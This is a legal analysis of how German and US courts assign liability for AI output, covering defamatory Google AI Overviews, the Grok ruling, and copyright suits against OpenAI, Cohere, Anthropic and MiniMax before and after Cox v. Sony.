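Article 6 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) protects companies that store information supplied by their users. Such a host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly to remove the content once it finds out. It also loses this protection against claims for damages if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same condition in an earlier directive. It held that a platform loses its protection only if it knows of specific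 illegal content, and that a general awareness that users upload illegal content is not enough.

America's Section 230 has no such exception for notice, but both laws cover only content that someone else provided. The Munich court held that Google could not rely on Article 6 or the notice-and-takedown rule for search engines because it had done more than host other people's information.

The DSA would not have prevented the injunction even if Google had been protected as a host. LG München I noted that Article 6 allows national courts to order a protected host to end or prevent a violation. Losing the protection matters more if a victim sues for damages, because a protected host without specific knowledge could have the claim dismissed.

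### Whether readers should check the links

Google argued that sensible users can see from the links that an overview summarises other people's pages, so they do not regard it as Google's own statement. It added that users know they should not trust AI-generated information blindly and can check it against the sources.

The court answered that these overviews went beyond their sources, and that a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if the audience could find the truth with more research. German press law already protects people against misleading front pages, because some readers see only the headline. The same applies to a short preview on a website if it makes sense on its own. An overview is also a complete statement, and these contained no sign that they might be unreliable. The court noted that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

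A prominent warning might have changed one part of this reasoning, though probably not the result. Judge Cason gave OpenAI's disclaimers considerable weight in *Walters*, but the reader in that case had special reasons for doubt, whereas the Munich court was considering people who had just searched for a company and the word "scam". A notice that AI makes mistakes would not have alerted them that the overview had the wrong company.

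### An order without compensation

The publishers did not ask for damages, and the judgment does not entitle them to any. Under section 823 of the Civil Code, a plaintiff seeking damages must normally show that the defendant acted intentionally or negligently. Section 824 covers false factual claims that endanger someone's credit or livelihood. It also applies to a defendant who did not know that a claim was false but should have known, which is a form of constructive knowledge.

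A German suit for damages would therefore raise the same questions about negligence as the American cases. Evidence that Google knew overviews often confused companies with similar names, for example, might show that it should have added a check. Fault would be easier to show for the overview of 10 February, which appeared after the complaints, than for the one of 20 January. A business in Wolf River's position could use the Munich reasoning to stop the false claim, but would have to prove more to recover the value of its lost contracts.

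Fault also matters if Google breaks the order, because German courts impose the fine only on a party that was at fault. By then Google has specific knowledge, since the order lists the claims it must not repeat. The fine goes to the state.

### Other German rulings

Several other German trial courts have considered who is responsible for AI-written text. In LG Hamburg (2025), Hamburg's regional court granted an order over a post by Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok had replied to a user in August 2025 that Campact, a German campaigning association, received much of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state funding, and xAI did not try to show that the claim was true.

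The Hamburg court held that the operator of Grok's account had adopted the chatbot's statements by presenting them there. It also thought users would give the post particular weight because the AI's output described its statements as based on facts. The order's short reasons do not mention an earlier complaint, so they support liability without notice more clearly than the Munich judgment does. But the reasons contain little argument, and the court did not compare Grok with a search engine or discuss the DSA.

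The regional court in Aachen followed Munich on 24 September 2026 in a case about Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in longer texts. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the plaintiff was a doctor and former professor. AI Mode had attributed to him a suspension from work, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. He complained on 28 August, the day he found out, but Google refused to act. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also had no effect.

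Pfitzer reports that the Aachen court relied on both Google's responsibility for the answers and its knowledge after two complaints. The court thought Google could easily have checked the statements by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have found that the statements were wrong. This may have been true in the doctor's case, but it is a risky general test, as Gemma's short-lived retraction in the Starbuck case shows. A model may also accept an unfounded objection from someone who does have a conviction. Comparing the statements with court records or the cited pages would be more reliable.

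In September 2025 Frankfurt's regional court rejected an application by surgeons who had complained about an AI overview on penis enlargement. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes the case as a competition-law claim about errors that might obstruct other businesses. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*, the court thought a false overview could be unlawful on this basis, but found that the text was "ultimately not false" when read in context.

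The clearest contrast with the Munich judgment is LG Berlin II (2026), decided four days later. A perfume company objected to AI Overviews and AI Mode answers that named cheaper imitations of its perfumes and linked to their sellers. The court held that users would see the texts as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to create content of its own. It found that Google did not control what the texts said, because that depended on which information published by others matched the query.

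The Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition. For the trademark claim, the perfume company had to show that Google used its brand names in Google's own commercial communication, a narrower question than whether Google had made a false statement. The company also chose not to argue that Google had failed to act after learning of a violation. The law firm SKW Schwarz, in its commentary *KI Flash* (2026), considers the two decisions compatible. In its reading, an overview that stays close to its sources may remain a search result, while one that adds conclusions, advice or invented facts becomes the provider's own statement.

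That explains the different results, but the courts also differed on what counts as control. The Munich court found Google responsible because it controls the algorithms, while the Berlin court found that Google lacked control because it does not steer the particular answer. Google has control over the system but usually not over individual answers, much as it has general knowledge of errors but usually lacks specific knowledge. In LG München I (2025), a copyright case from November 2025, another chamber of the Munich court also relied on control over the system. It held that a model's operators, not users who enter simple prompts, are responsible for infringing outputs.

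### Whether this is a fair rule

The main argument for direct liability is that victims might otherwise have nobody to sue. The publishers could not demand a correction from the law firm whose article the overview cited, because the article did not mention them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could also refuse to remove a false claim that took some work to disprove.

This is a strong argument against limiting the duty to obvious violations, but a weaker one against requiring notice. A duty to investigate every serious complaint would also have given the publishers a remedy from February onwards. Direct liability adds protection against a company that corrects an error but won't promise to prevent it from recurring. It does not repair the harm done before anyone complained, since an injunction only covers future conduct.

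*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by another law firm, Grünecker, favours the Berlin approach. It warns that treating every answer as the provider's statement could greatly increase liability and encourage companies to block too much. If only 1 in 100 victims of the hypothetical chatbot's 1,000 weekly false accusations obtained an order, the company would have to obey about 520 new orders a year, each covering claims that its model might phrase in many ways.

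Over-blocking is a particular danger because the Munich ruling covers more than invented facts. Google pointed to customers who had complained online about unjustified payment demands and subscriptions they had paid for but not received. The court replied that reviews by unknown users did not show that the complaints were true. A review site can carry such complaints until someone notifies it of a violation, but Google may have to prove them if its overview restates them as facts. Google's safest response would be to leave out all criticism of businesses, including accurate warnings about scams. It could reduce the risk by clearly attributing the complaints to reviewers, although the judgment does not say whether that would be enough.

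The objection that precautions are impossible is stronger against damages than against an order to stop. The Munich order only forbids Google to repeat particular claims about two companies. It does not require Google to prevent every false accusation by a language model, which no known method can do. Google could block overviews for searches that combine the companies' names with words like "scam", and users would still see the links. If a forbidden claim appeared despite every reasonable precaution, the fault requirement would give Google a defence against the fine.

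The court's reasoning applies less well to a chatbot without search results. Users are even more likely to regard its answer as the company's own, since there are no links it might have come from. But when the model answers from its training alone, the company has no cited pages to compare with the answer, and if it blocks the answer, the user gets nothing in its place. Grünecker suggests that the duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search companies than whose statement it is. That duty would also be the easiest part of the Munich approach to apply to chatbots.

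### The appeal

Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). As of early December 2026, no decision has been publicly reported. An appeal would go to Munich's higher regional court, and preliminary injunction cases cannot be appealed further to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. An ordinary lawsuit would have to reach the Federal Court of Justice before it could decide whether its search engine rules cover AI Overviews.

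The higher regional court could uphold the injunction on the narrower ground that Google had received complaints and a similar overview still appeared eight days later. Google would then remain bound by the order, but whether it is liable before anyone complains would remain undecided.

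## Copyright before March 2026: how specific knowledge of infringement had to be

American copyright law also makes anyone who copies a protected work without permission or a valid defence directly liable for infringement, even if they had no idea that the work was protected. Knowledge matters for contributory infringement, which means helping or encouraging someone else to infringe. Before the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026, lower courts held defendants liable if they knew of another person's infringement and materially contributed to it, but disagreed about how specific that knowledge had to be. In 2025 judges applied these rules to AI companies in five rulings, which are now outdated on this point because knowledge and a material contribution are no longer enough for liability.

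### Copying needs no knowledge

Fourteen publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian company that makes the language model Command. In *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, Judge McMahon (2025) wrote that to establish direct infringement, the publishers had to show that they owned valid copyrights and that Cohere had copied original parts of their works. Copyright does not protect the facts in a news story, so an answer that reports them in different words does not infringe.

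The publishers attached 75 examples of Command's output, 50 of which allegedly included verbatim copies. When an investigator asked about "the unknowability of the undecided voter", the answer allegedly repeated eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article almost unchanged. If Cohere made that copy, it does not matter whether anyone there had read the article or the answer.

Knowledge can still affect how much a direct infringer pays. Under the Copyright Act, a court can generally award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to think it was infringing.

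A model can produce such copies from passages it memorised during training, which is most likely for text that appears many times in the training data, such as the lyrics of a popular song. It can also repeat the contents of a web page that its software fetches when the user asks a question. Command has a feature that fetches web pages in this way.

### Who makes the copy

An AI company can argue that the user made the copy by asking for it. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court held that when a customer ordered a recording on a cable company's remote equipment, the customer made the copy, not the company. A user who asks a chatbot for the full lyrics of a song resembles that customer, but a user who asks about undecided voters and receives most of an article does not, because they didn't request a particular article and could not have known they would get one.

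Plaintiffs therefore plead both direct and contributory infringement. When *The New York Times* and other news organisations sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, they claimed that the companies had infringed directly and, in case the court blamed the users, that they had contributed to the users' infringement. Commenting on McCarthy's *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling*, a guest post on Goldman's blog, Eric Goldman wrote that the contributory claim stops OpenAI from escaping liability by "throwing users under the bus". If American courts held operators responsible for infringing outputs, as the Munich copyright ruling of November 2025 did, copyright owners would hardly need the contributory claim, and what the operators knew would seldom matter.

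The contributory claim requires at least one user who infringed. Plaintiffs cannot see other people's conversations, so their examples usually come from their own investigators. But an investigator who copies an article with the owner's permission may not be infringing. In *Matthew Bender v. West* (1998), the legal publisher West lost at summary judgment partly because the only infringing user it could identify was its own lawyer.

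McMahon distinguished that case because West had already had the chance to gather evidence. She held that, at the start of a lawsuit, 75 examples gave enough reason to expect that discovery would reveal infringement by others. Cohere objected that the investigators had to break its terms of service to get these outputs, but she thought this irrelevant. *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, accepts that the objection is irrelevant to a motion to dismiss but predicts that it will matter at trial. If only a skilled investigator can extract an article, the example is weak evidence of what ordinary users receive.

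Copyright owners can also claim vicarious infringement, which requires that a user infringed but not that the defendant knew about it. The defendant must have the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it. Eight music publishers led by Concord made this claim against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, over copied song lyrics. They alleged that Anthropic earns money each time a user requests their lyrics and again when Claude's output copies them. Judge Eumi Lee of the Northern District of California let the claim proceed in *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025).

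### Knowing that some customers will infringe

Sony had general knowledge of infringement when it sold video recorders, because it could be sure that some buyers would use them to copy films unlawfully. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court added that a company that promotes its product as a way to infringe is liable even if the product has lawful uses.

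OpenAI and Microsoft relied on *Sony*, arguing that people mostly use chatbots lawfully. Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York rejected the argument in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). He noted that *Sony* was decided after a trial and concerned whether a court may infer a guilty intent from the product alone. He also thought the facts differed, since Sony's only contact with its customers was at the sale, whereas a chatbot company answers each request, and Sony did not use other people's films to make its recorders. Stein compared the AI companies to the film producer in *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), who had supplied the work itself, not just a means of copying it, by making an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur*, and was liable when others exhibited it.

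A chatbot company's continuing contact with users is the more important difference for knowledge. Sony could not find out what a customer recorded at home, or stop it. A chatbot company can record requests and answers, and block an answer before the user sees it. The comparison with *Kalem* bears more on how much the company contributed than on what it knew. It is also imperfect, because the film's producer knew that he was adapting *Ben Hur*, while nobody at OpenAI chooses which article its model will repeat.

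### The greeting cards

Each federal appeals court covers a region called a circuit, and trial judges in that region must follow its decisions. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, required specific knowledge for contributory infringement. In *Luvdarts v. AT&T Mobility*, Judge O'Scannlain (2013) explained how specific that knowledge had to be.

Luvdarts sold multimedia greeting cards that people could send by mobile phone. Each carried a notice that the buyer could share it only once, but nothing prevented recipients from forwarding it to as many people as they liked. Luvdarts sued four phone carriers whose networks transmitted the messages. It had sent the carriers 150-page lists of titles and demanded "accountability" for unauthorised distribution between May 2008 and November 2009.

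The court upheld the dismissal of the suit. The lists apparently contained every title in which Luvdarts held a copyright, without indicating who had infringed which ones, or when. O'Scannlain considered them no better than a general notice that infringement was happening. Even a long, precise list can therefore give only general knowledge if it identifies the works and not the infringements.

Luvdarts could hardly have given more specific notice, because it could not read strangers' messages. With a chatbot, however, a copyright owner can enter prompts, save the copied text and send both to the company. That would show that the model can reproduce a particular article, though it would not identify another user who had received the text.

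The Ninth Circuit's wording leaves room for evidence of what a system can reproduce. Some of its decisions require knowledge of "specific acts of infringement". But in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the court required actual knowledge that specific infringing material was available through the defendant's system, and a failure to take simple measures against further harm. Suppose an AI company tests its model on 500 songs and finds that it reproduces the lyrics of 200. The company then knows which lyrics its system makes available, but not whether any customer has asked for them. It would come much closer to meeting the *Perfect 10* wording than to meeting a requirement to know of specific acts.

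### Wilful blindness and carelessness

Courts treat a wilfully blind defendant as if it had actual knowledge. The leading definition of wilful blindness comes from a patent case about deep fryers, the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to make fryers for an American company. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it had copied the design. He failed to find SEB's patent and issued a favourable opinion.

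The Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A jury could find both here, because Pentalpha knew the design was valuable and had withheld information from its lawyer. Recklessness and negligence are not enough, because neither requires a deliberate effort to avoid the truth.

Luvdarts claimed that the carriers had been wilfully blind to infringement, but it alleged at most that they had been indifferent to the risk of infringement when they ran their networks. It did not allege that they had taken steps to avoid learning of it.

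For an AI company, the distinction could depend on why it lacks records. A company that neglects to check whether its model copies lyrics may be careless. If its engineers propose a check and a manager cancels it so that nobody will find copied lyrics, the company has taken a deliberate action to remain ignorant. Deleting conversations to protect users' privacy differs from both cases, because the company has a reason other than avoiding knowledge of copying.

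It was less clear how specific the company's suspicion had to be. O'Scannlain first wrote of blindness to "specific facts", but then required only a belief that infringement was likely occurring on the carriers' networks. Under the second wording, a company with general knowledge could be liable for infringements it had never heard of if it deliberately avoided learning more. That rule would make sense, since a defendant who avoids learning the details will rarely have a detailed suspicion.

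### Reason to know

The Second Circuit, which includes New York, also accepted constructive knowledge. A defendant was liable if it knew or had "reason to know" of the infringement, whatever it actually believed. According to Stein, the plaintiff did not have to show that the defendant knew of specific infringements, but had to show more than a generalised knowledge that infringement was possible. Courts considered whether the defendant had investigated the infringement or had reason to investigate it. They took account of letters demanding that the defendant stop the infringement, its employees' statements, its advertising and its experience in the industry.

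This standard corresponds roughly to knowing about a category of outputs. A company that knew people were using its model to obtain a particular newspaper's articles might meet it, even if the company couldn't name a user or an article. Knowing only that the model sometimes copies something would not be enough.

If general suspicion were enough, a phone company could be liable for messages it has no practical way of finding. But requiring specific knowledge gives a company a reason not to look, and the copyright owner may be unable to supply the details. McMahon noted that outsiders cannot see infringement through Command. The second problem seems more serious for chatbots, because the company can search its own outputs for copied text much more easily than the owner can.

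The Second Circuit's rule also had a legal weakness. ChatGPT Is Eating the World questioned whether "reason to know" had survived *Global-Tech*, which requires more than negligence. In an earlier case against the internet provider Cox, the Fourth Circuit had held that negligence was not enough and required at least wilful blindness. *Global-Tech* did not settle the question for copyright, because the Supreme Court was interpreting a patent statute and contributory copyright infringement is judge-made law. But the Court had already borrowed from patent law in *Grokster*, so it was reasonable to argue that *Global-Tech* applied to copyright too.

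### What the plaintiffs alleged

All five AI rulings decided motions to dismiss. Anthropic won the first, in March 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, Judge Lee held that the music publishers had to allege more than that unidentified users "might" use Claude to find their lyrics. At the hearing, the publishers appeared to acknowledge that they or their investigators had entered at least some of their example prompts. Lee did not decide whether such prompts could count, because the complaint referred only generically to "users". The claim failed because the publishers did not adequately allege either an infringing user or Anthropic's knowledge, and Anthropic could hardly have known of an infringement that the publishers had not identified.

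Stein published his reasons in the *New York Times* case on 4 April 2025. The news organisations had alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft knew they were training models on protected articles, and that reports of users obtaining copied text were "widely publicized". The *Times* had also told the companies that their tools infringed its works. Stein held that these facts gave the companies at least a reason to investigate and uncover users' infringement.

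He also relied on an allegation that training on so many articles would "inevitably" lead the models to display some of them. Mark Walters's similar argument failed in his libel case because Walters had to show what someone believed about one particular statement. Under "reason to know", near certainty that the models would display some articles could count, because the company did not have to know which ones.

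Stein's conclusion that infringement was "central to [defendants'] business model" was less convincing. He took the phrase from a case against ReDigi, a market for second-hand digital music, where every sale involved copying a song, whereas most answers from ChatGPT have nothing to do with newspaper articles. If the whole model depends on copied text, as alleged, then training is central to the business, but it does not follow that copying by users is.

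In October 2025 Lee revived the claim against Anthropic. The publishers had amended their complaint to allege that Anthropic had learned through its filters, known as guardrails, that actual users were obtaining the publishers' lyrics. Lee considered this allegation enough even under the Ninth Circuit's stricter standard. She therefore did not decide whether "reason to know" would also be enough, a question she described as unsettled in that circuit.

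On 13 November McMahon refused to dismiss the claims against Cohere. The publishers alleged that Cohere had designed Command to copy their articles and deliver them to users. They had put copyright notices on their works, instructed Cohere's web-crawling software not to copy their sites, and sent the company a letter telling it to stop. Cohere argued that it could be liable only if it actually knew of specific infringements. McMahon said this was not the law in the Second Circuit.

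The evidence that the copying was by design is stronger here than in the *New York Times* case. A memorised passage may be an unwanted by-product of training, but Command's retrieval feature allegedly copies articles before answering. Users could open the "Under the Hood" panel and read the full text, including articles the publisher charges for. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* reports that McMahon also allowed a claim that Cohere had induced infringement, partly because it advertised Command as a way to get the latest news.

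Judge Stein (2025) dealt with a similar claim in a single paragraph of his 15 December ruling in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Ziff Davis, which owns the websites CNET, Mashable and IGN, had sued OpenAI over copied articles. Stein referred to his April opinion and held that the examples of copied text and the publicised cases of infringement were enough. He did not mention any earlier complaint from Ziff Davis. Of the five rulings, this one went furthest in accepting general knowledge.

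The same evidence could lead to different results in New York and California. The last column applies the reasoning in *Luvdarts*:

| Evidence | What the company learns | Under "reason to know" | If knowledge must be specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notices and instructions not to copy | Which works the owner protects | Helpful | Not enough |
| Press reports of users obtaining copied articles | That this kind of infringement happens | A reason to investigate | Probably not enough |
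| A letter saying that a model infringes the sender's works | That one owner's works are affected | Strong evidence | Depends on how precisely it identifies the infringement |
| A record of a user's prompt and the copied text | One particular infringement | Enough | Enough |

Stein and McMahon had good reason to treat the instructions to web crawlers differently, because they were considering different questions. Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had broken a separate law against bypassing access controls, and Stein answered that such instructions control access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign does. McMahon was concerned with notice, and such a sign does give people notice that they should stay off the grass.

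None of these rulings established that a company had the knowledge alleged. After *Cox v. Sony*, the news organisations and Ziff Davis dropped their claims of contributory infringement by material contribution, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The publishers suing Cohere also dropped theirs, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026).

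### Whether a filter proves knowledge

The revived claim against Anthropic depended on the company's efforts to prevent copying. The publishers made four allegations about its filters:

- Anthropic introduced them after detecting specific instances of infringement.
- It collected users' prompts and Claude's outputs, including copied lyrics, to improve them.
- It became aware of a user's prompt each time a request for lyrics triggered a filter.
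- It studied how users evaded the filters, and cases in which the filters failed and Claude produced infringing text.

Lee held that these allegations, taken together, amounted to actual knowledge of specific infringements. Anthropic replied that they were "not true", but she could not consider that denial at that stage.

The allegations differ in strength. If a company installed a filter because it had read that language models copy lyrics, without having seen its own model do so, the filter is evidence of general knowledge, or at most knowledge of a category. If the company installed it after finding copies of particular songs, it had specific knowledge of those infringements, but not necessarily of later ones.

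A triggered filter is weaker evidence than it seems, because it records only the attempts it blocked. Suppose users request protected lyrics 10,000 times a week, and a filter blocks and records 9,500 of these requests. The records are very specific, but they omit the 500 copied lyrics that reached users. If staff later read a sample of conversations and find eight copied lyrics, the company knows of eight infringements. The fourth allegation is therefore the most important, because it concerns copies that users received.

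Using these studies as evidence gives companies an incentive not to look for failures. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, a company that installed no filter and read no conversations might have had too little knowledge to be liable, while a competitor that looked for failures in order to fix them would have created evidence against itself. The law limits the use of repairs made after a harm to prove fault, but this limit would not have helped Anthropic much with infringements after it installed the filters.

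Failing to install a protection system also carried some risk. O'Scannlain noted in *Luvdarts* that it can be circumstantial evidence that a company wants to promote infringement. Under *Grokster*, however, a missing filter is not enough to make the seller of a product with substantial lawful uses liable without other evidence of intent. Even so, a plaintiff could use either choice against a company, citing the lack of a filter as a sign of bad intent or the presence of one as a sign of knowledge.

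Filters can also help a company. They reduce infringements and therefore possible claims. Anthropic had agreed to keep its existing filters, and Loeb & Loeb reports that this resolved the part of the publishers' injunction request that concerned Claude's output. At trial, an effective filter would support the argument that only investigators using unusual prompts could obtain the lyrics. The judge in *Walters* treated OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors as a point in its favour, but she had evidence of those efforts, while Lee had only allegations.

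Because *Perfect 10* also requires that the defendant failed to take simple measures, courts can use the evidence of knowledge without punishing a company for the precaution that produced it. A company that finds eight copied lyrics and promptly blocks those songs knows about the infringement but has taken the measures required. It would be much more exposed to liability if it found them and left its filter unchanged. Lee quoted this requirement but did not discuss whether Anthropic had taken such measures, because Anthropic disputed only its knowledge in the motion.

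In the same order, Lee accepted less specific knowledge for a claim about copyright notices. Federal law prohibits removing these notices when the defendant knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that doing so will conceal infringement. The publishers alleged that some of Anthropic's founders understood that models memorise and repeat much of their training text, and that the founders chose a program for extracting text from web pages because it removed notices more effectively than an alternative. Lee held that these allegations were enough to infer reasonable grounds to know. The founders did not have to know which songs Claude would repeat, because the statutory test was what they could expect to result from removing the notices.

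## Copyright after Cox v. Sony: why knowledge alone no longer suffices

In 2025, judges in the AI copyright cases disagreed about how specific a company's knowledge of its users' infringement had to be. That disagreement became much less important on 25 March 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. Even detailed knowledge that they do so does not prove that intent.

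### 163,148 notices

Cox sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Sony and other music companies used MarkMonitor, whose software detects people sharing copyrighted songs and traces them to an internet address. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an address where someone had apparently infringed. Cox could match an address to a subscriber's account but not to an individual user, since everyone in a household, coffee shop or dormitory normally shares one address.

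Cox warned a subscriber after the second infringement notice. If more notices arrived, it suspended access until the subscriber responded, and after 13 the subscriber risked termination. Cox said this system ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, compared with hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. Sony also quoted Cox employees who did not want to lose revenue by acting on the notices.

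A jury found Cox liable for wilfully infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or about $99,800 per work. The Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the finding of contributory infringement but rejected vicarious infringement, because Cox had not profited directly from its subscribers' copying. It also set aside the award and ordered a new trial on damages. The Supreme Court then reversed the contributory infringement finding, leaving no basis for damages. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and six joined Thomas's opinion.

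### Encouragement, or a tool with no lawful use

A copyright owner can now prove a provider's intent in only two ways. The owner can show inducement, meaning the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, or show that the service is "tailored to" infringement, meaning it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Thomas took the first rule from *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), where two companies had marketed file-sharing software as a tool for infringement. He took the second from *Sony v. Universal* (1984), where people could lawfully use the Betamax video recorder to record a television programme and watch it later. He noted that patent law has the same two rules.

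Cox fitted neither. Its warnings and suspensions discouraged infringement, and people use internet access for countless lawful purposes.

The Fourth Circuit had considered it sufficient for liability that Cox kept serving customers it knew would infringe. Justice Thomas disagreed, writing that a provider is not liable merely because it knew about infringement and did too little to stop it. A dozen notices about one account may prove that Cox knew about the infringement, but not that Cox wanted it to happen, and more notices or more precise ones would not change that.

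The older cases give less support than Thomas suggests to the rule that knowledge alone does not suffice. In the earlier *Sony* case, the Court refused to base liability on knowledge, but the manufacturer knew only what buyers in general might do and had no further contact with them. Cox knew which accounts were involved and could disconnect them. Thomas's better argument is that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so the Court should be reluctant to add to the few forms of liability it has recognised. Tyler Ochoa, a law professor, writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority seemingly rejected a standard that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years.

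Thomas also reinterpreted *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), a case about an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur*. Judge Stein had used it to argue that OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to infringement by supplying the copied work itself. Thomas cited it as a case of inducement, because the film's producer had advertised the infringing use. On that reading, a newspaper can rely on *Kalem* only if the AI company advertised its chatbot as a way to get the newspaper's articles.

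### Sotomayor's alternative

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but objected to limiting contributory liability to two theories. In *Grokster*, the Court had said that *Sony v. Universal* left room for other rules based on fault. She would have considered aiding and abetting, which makes a person liable for deliberately helping someone else commit a wrong.

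Sotomayor objected that the majority's rule would let an internet provider knowingly sell a connection to a website that hosts only pirated works, or to a customer who explains that another provider cut him off after years of piracy. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects providers from liability for their users' infringement if they have a reasonable policy of terminating repeat infringers. Cox's lawyer conceded that this protection would no longer do anything for internet providers. Thomas answered that the statute creates defences but does not impose liability. He is right about the text, but Sotomayor better explains why Congress thought providers needed the protection.

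Her own reasoning still depends on what the provider knew. She relied on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which plaintiffs claimed that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by the Islamic State group (ISIS). The companies allegedly knew that ISIS used their platforms for propaganda and recruitment, did too little to remove that content, and promoted ISIS posts through their algorithms. The Court rejected the claim because general awareness that terrorists are among a platform's users is not enough. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong to help it succeed, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that ISIS received any special treatment.

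Still, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Sotomayor gave the example of someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. The person who handed over the gun may count as intending to help, even if they did not want anyone shot.

Knowledge has to be specific. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court had little doubt that gun makers knew some dealers were selling unlawfully to Mexican drug cartels. Because Mexico did not identify particular sales, the Court held that its general accusation required evidence of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance".

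Sotomayor found a similar gap in what Cox knew. After three notices about a family home, Cox would know that someone was substantially certain to infringe again through that connection, but not whether that person was a parent, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. The gap seems less important for a single home than she suggests, since whoever is infringing still uses the connection Cox supplies. It matters more for a hospital, or for a small regional provider that buys its connection from Cox, because most people who depend on that connection may have done nothing wrong.

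A chatbot company usually knows much more, because it can link each request and answer to an account. If one account extracted a newspaper's articles every morning, and staff knew and kept serving it, the company might be liable under Sotomayor's reasoning. But only two of the nine justices would allow such a claim.

### The claims that news organisations gave up

The news organisations suing OpenAI had based their contributory infringement claim mainly on knowledge. OpenAI asked Judge Stein to reject the claim on the pleadings alone (the parties' written claims and answers). *The New York Times* dropped it in June 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*.

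In his August orders, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World quotes, Stein dismissed the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by users. He dismissed it "with prejudice", so the news organisations cannot bring it again. He also refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft, finding that they had not shown good cause for changing their complaints. Good cause is a procedural standard, so his refusal is little evidence of whether the new theories could have met the test in *Cox*.

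Ziff Davis lost its active contributory claim with prejudice too. Its claims about several other models, including o1 and GPT-5, were on hold. Stein dismissed the contributory part of those without prejudice, so Ziff Davis can try again if it finds evidence of intent. The Center for Investigative Reporting also removed its contributory claim, and the publishers suing Cohere dropped theirs in July.

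The direct infringement claims remain, but if a court decides that users make the infringing copies, a newspaper can no longer hold OpenAI liable by showing that it knew about the copies and helped. *Cox* therefore gives AI companies a stronger reason to argue that their users are responsible.

The decision also reduces the value of evidence that persuaded judges in 2025, such as press reports of copying and letters of complaint. Judge Lee had accepted records from Anthropic's filters as a sign that the company knew users were obtaining song lyrics. Such records could still prove knowledge, but a music publisher would also need evidence that Anthropic encouraged the copying or supplied a service with no other significant use.

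### Advertising a character

Film studios have had more success because they can point to advertisements. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the companies behind Hailuo AI, an image and video generator that operates under the name MiniMax. One defendant, Nanonoble of Singapore, asked the court in April 2026 to dismiss the case, relying partly on *Cox*, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney's copyright claims* (2026).

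Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused in May to dismiss movie studios' copyright claims against Minimax, finding that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement" (MLex, *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios*, 2026).

The defendants marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) describes how they advertised on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram with AI-generated pictures of the studios' superheroes, and paid Instagram users to promote the service with similar pictures. The court held that this targeted advertising could amount to inducement. The studios had also sent a letter documenting the infringements, but under *Cox* an unanswered letter alone would not have been enough.

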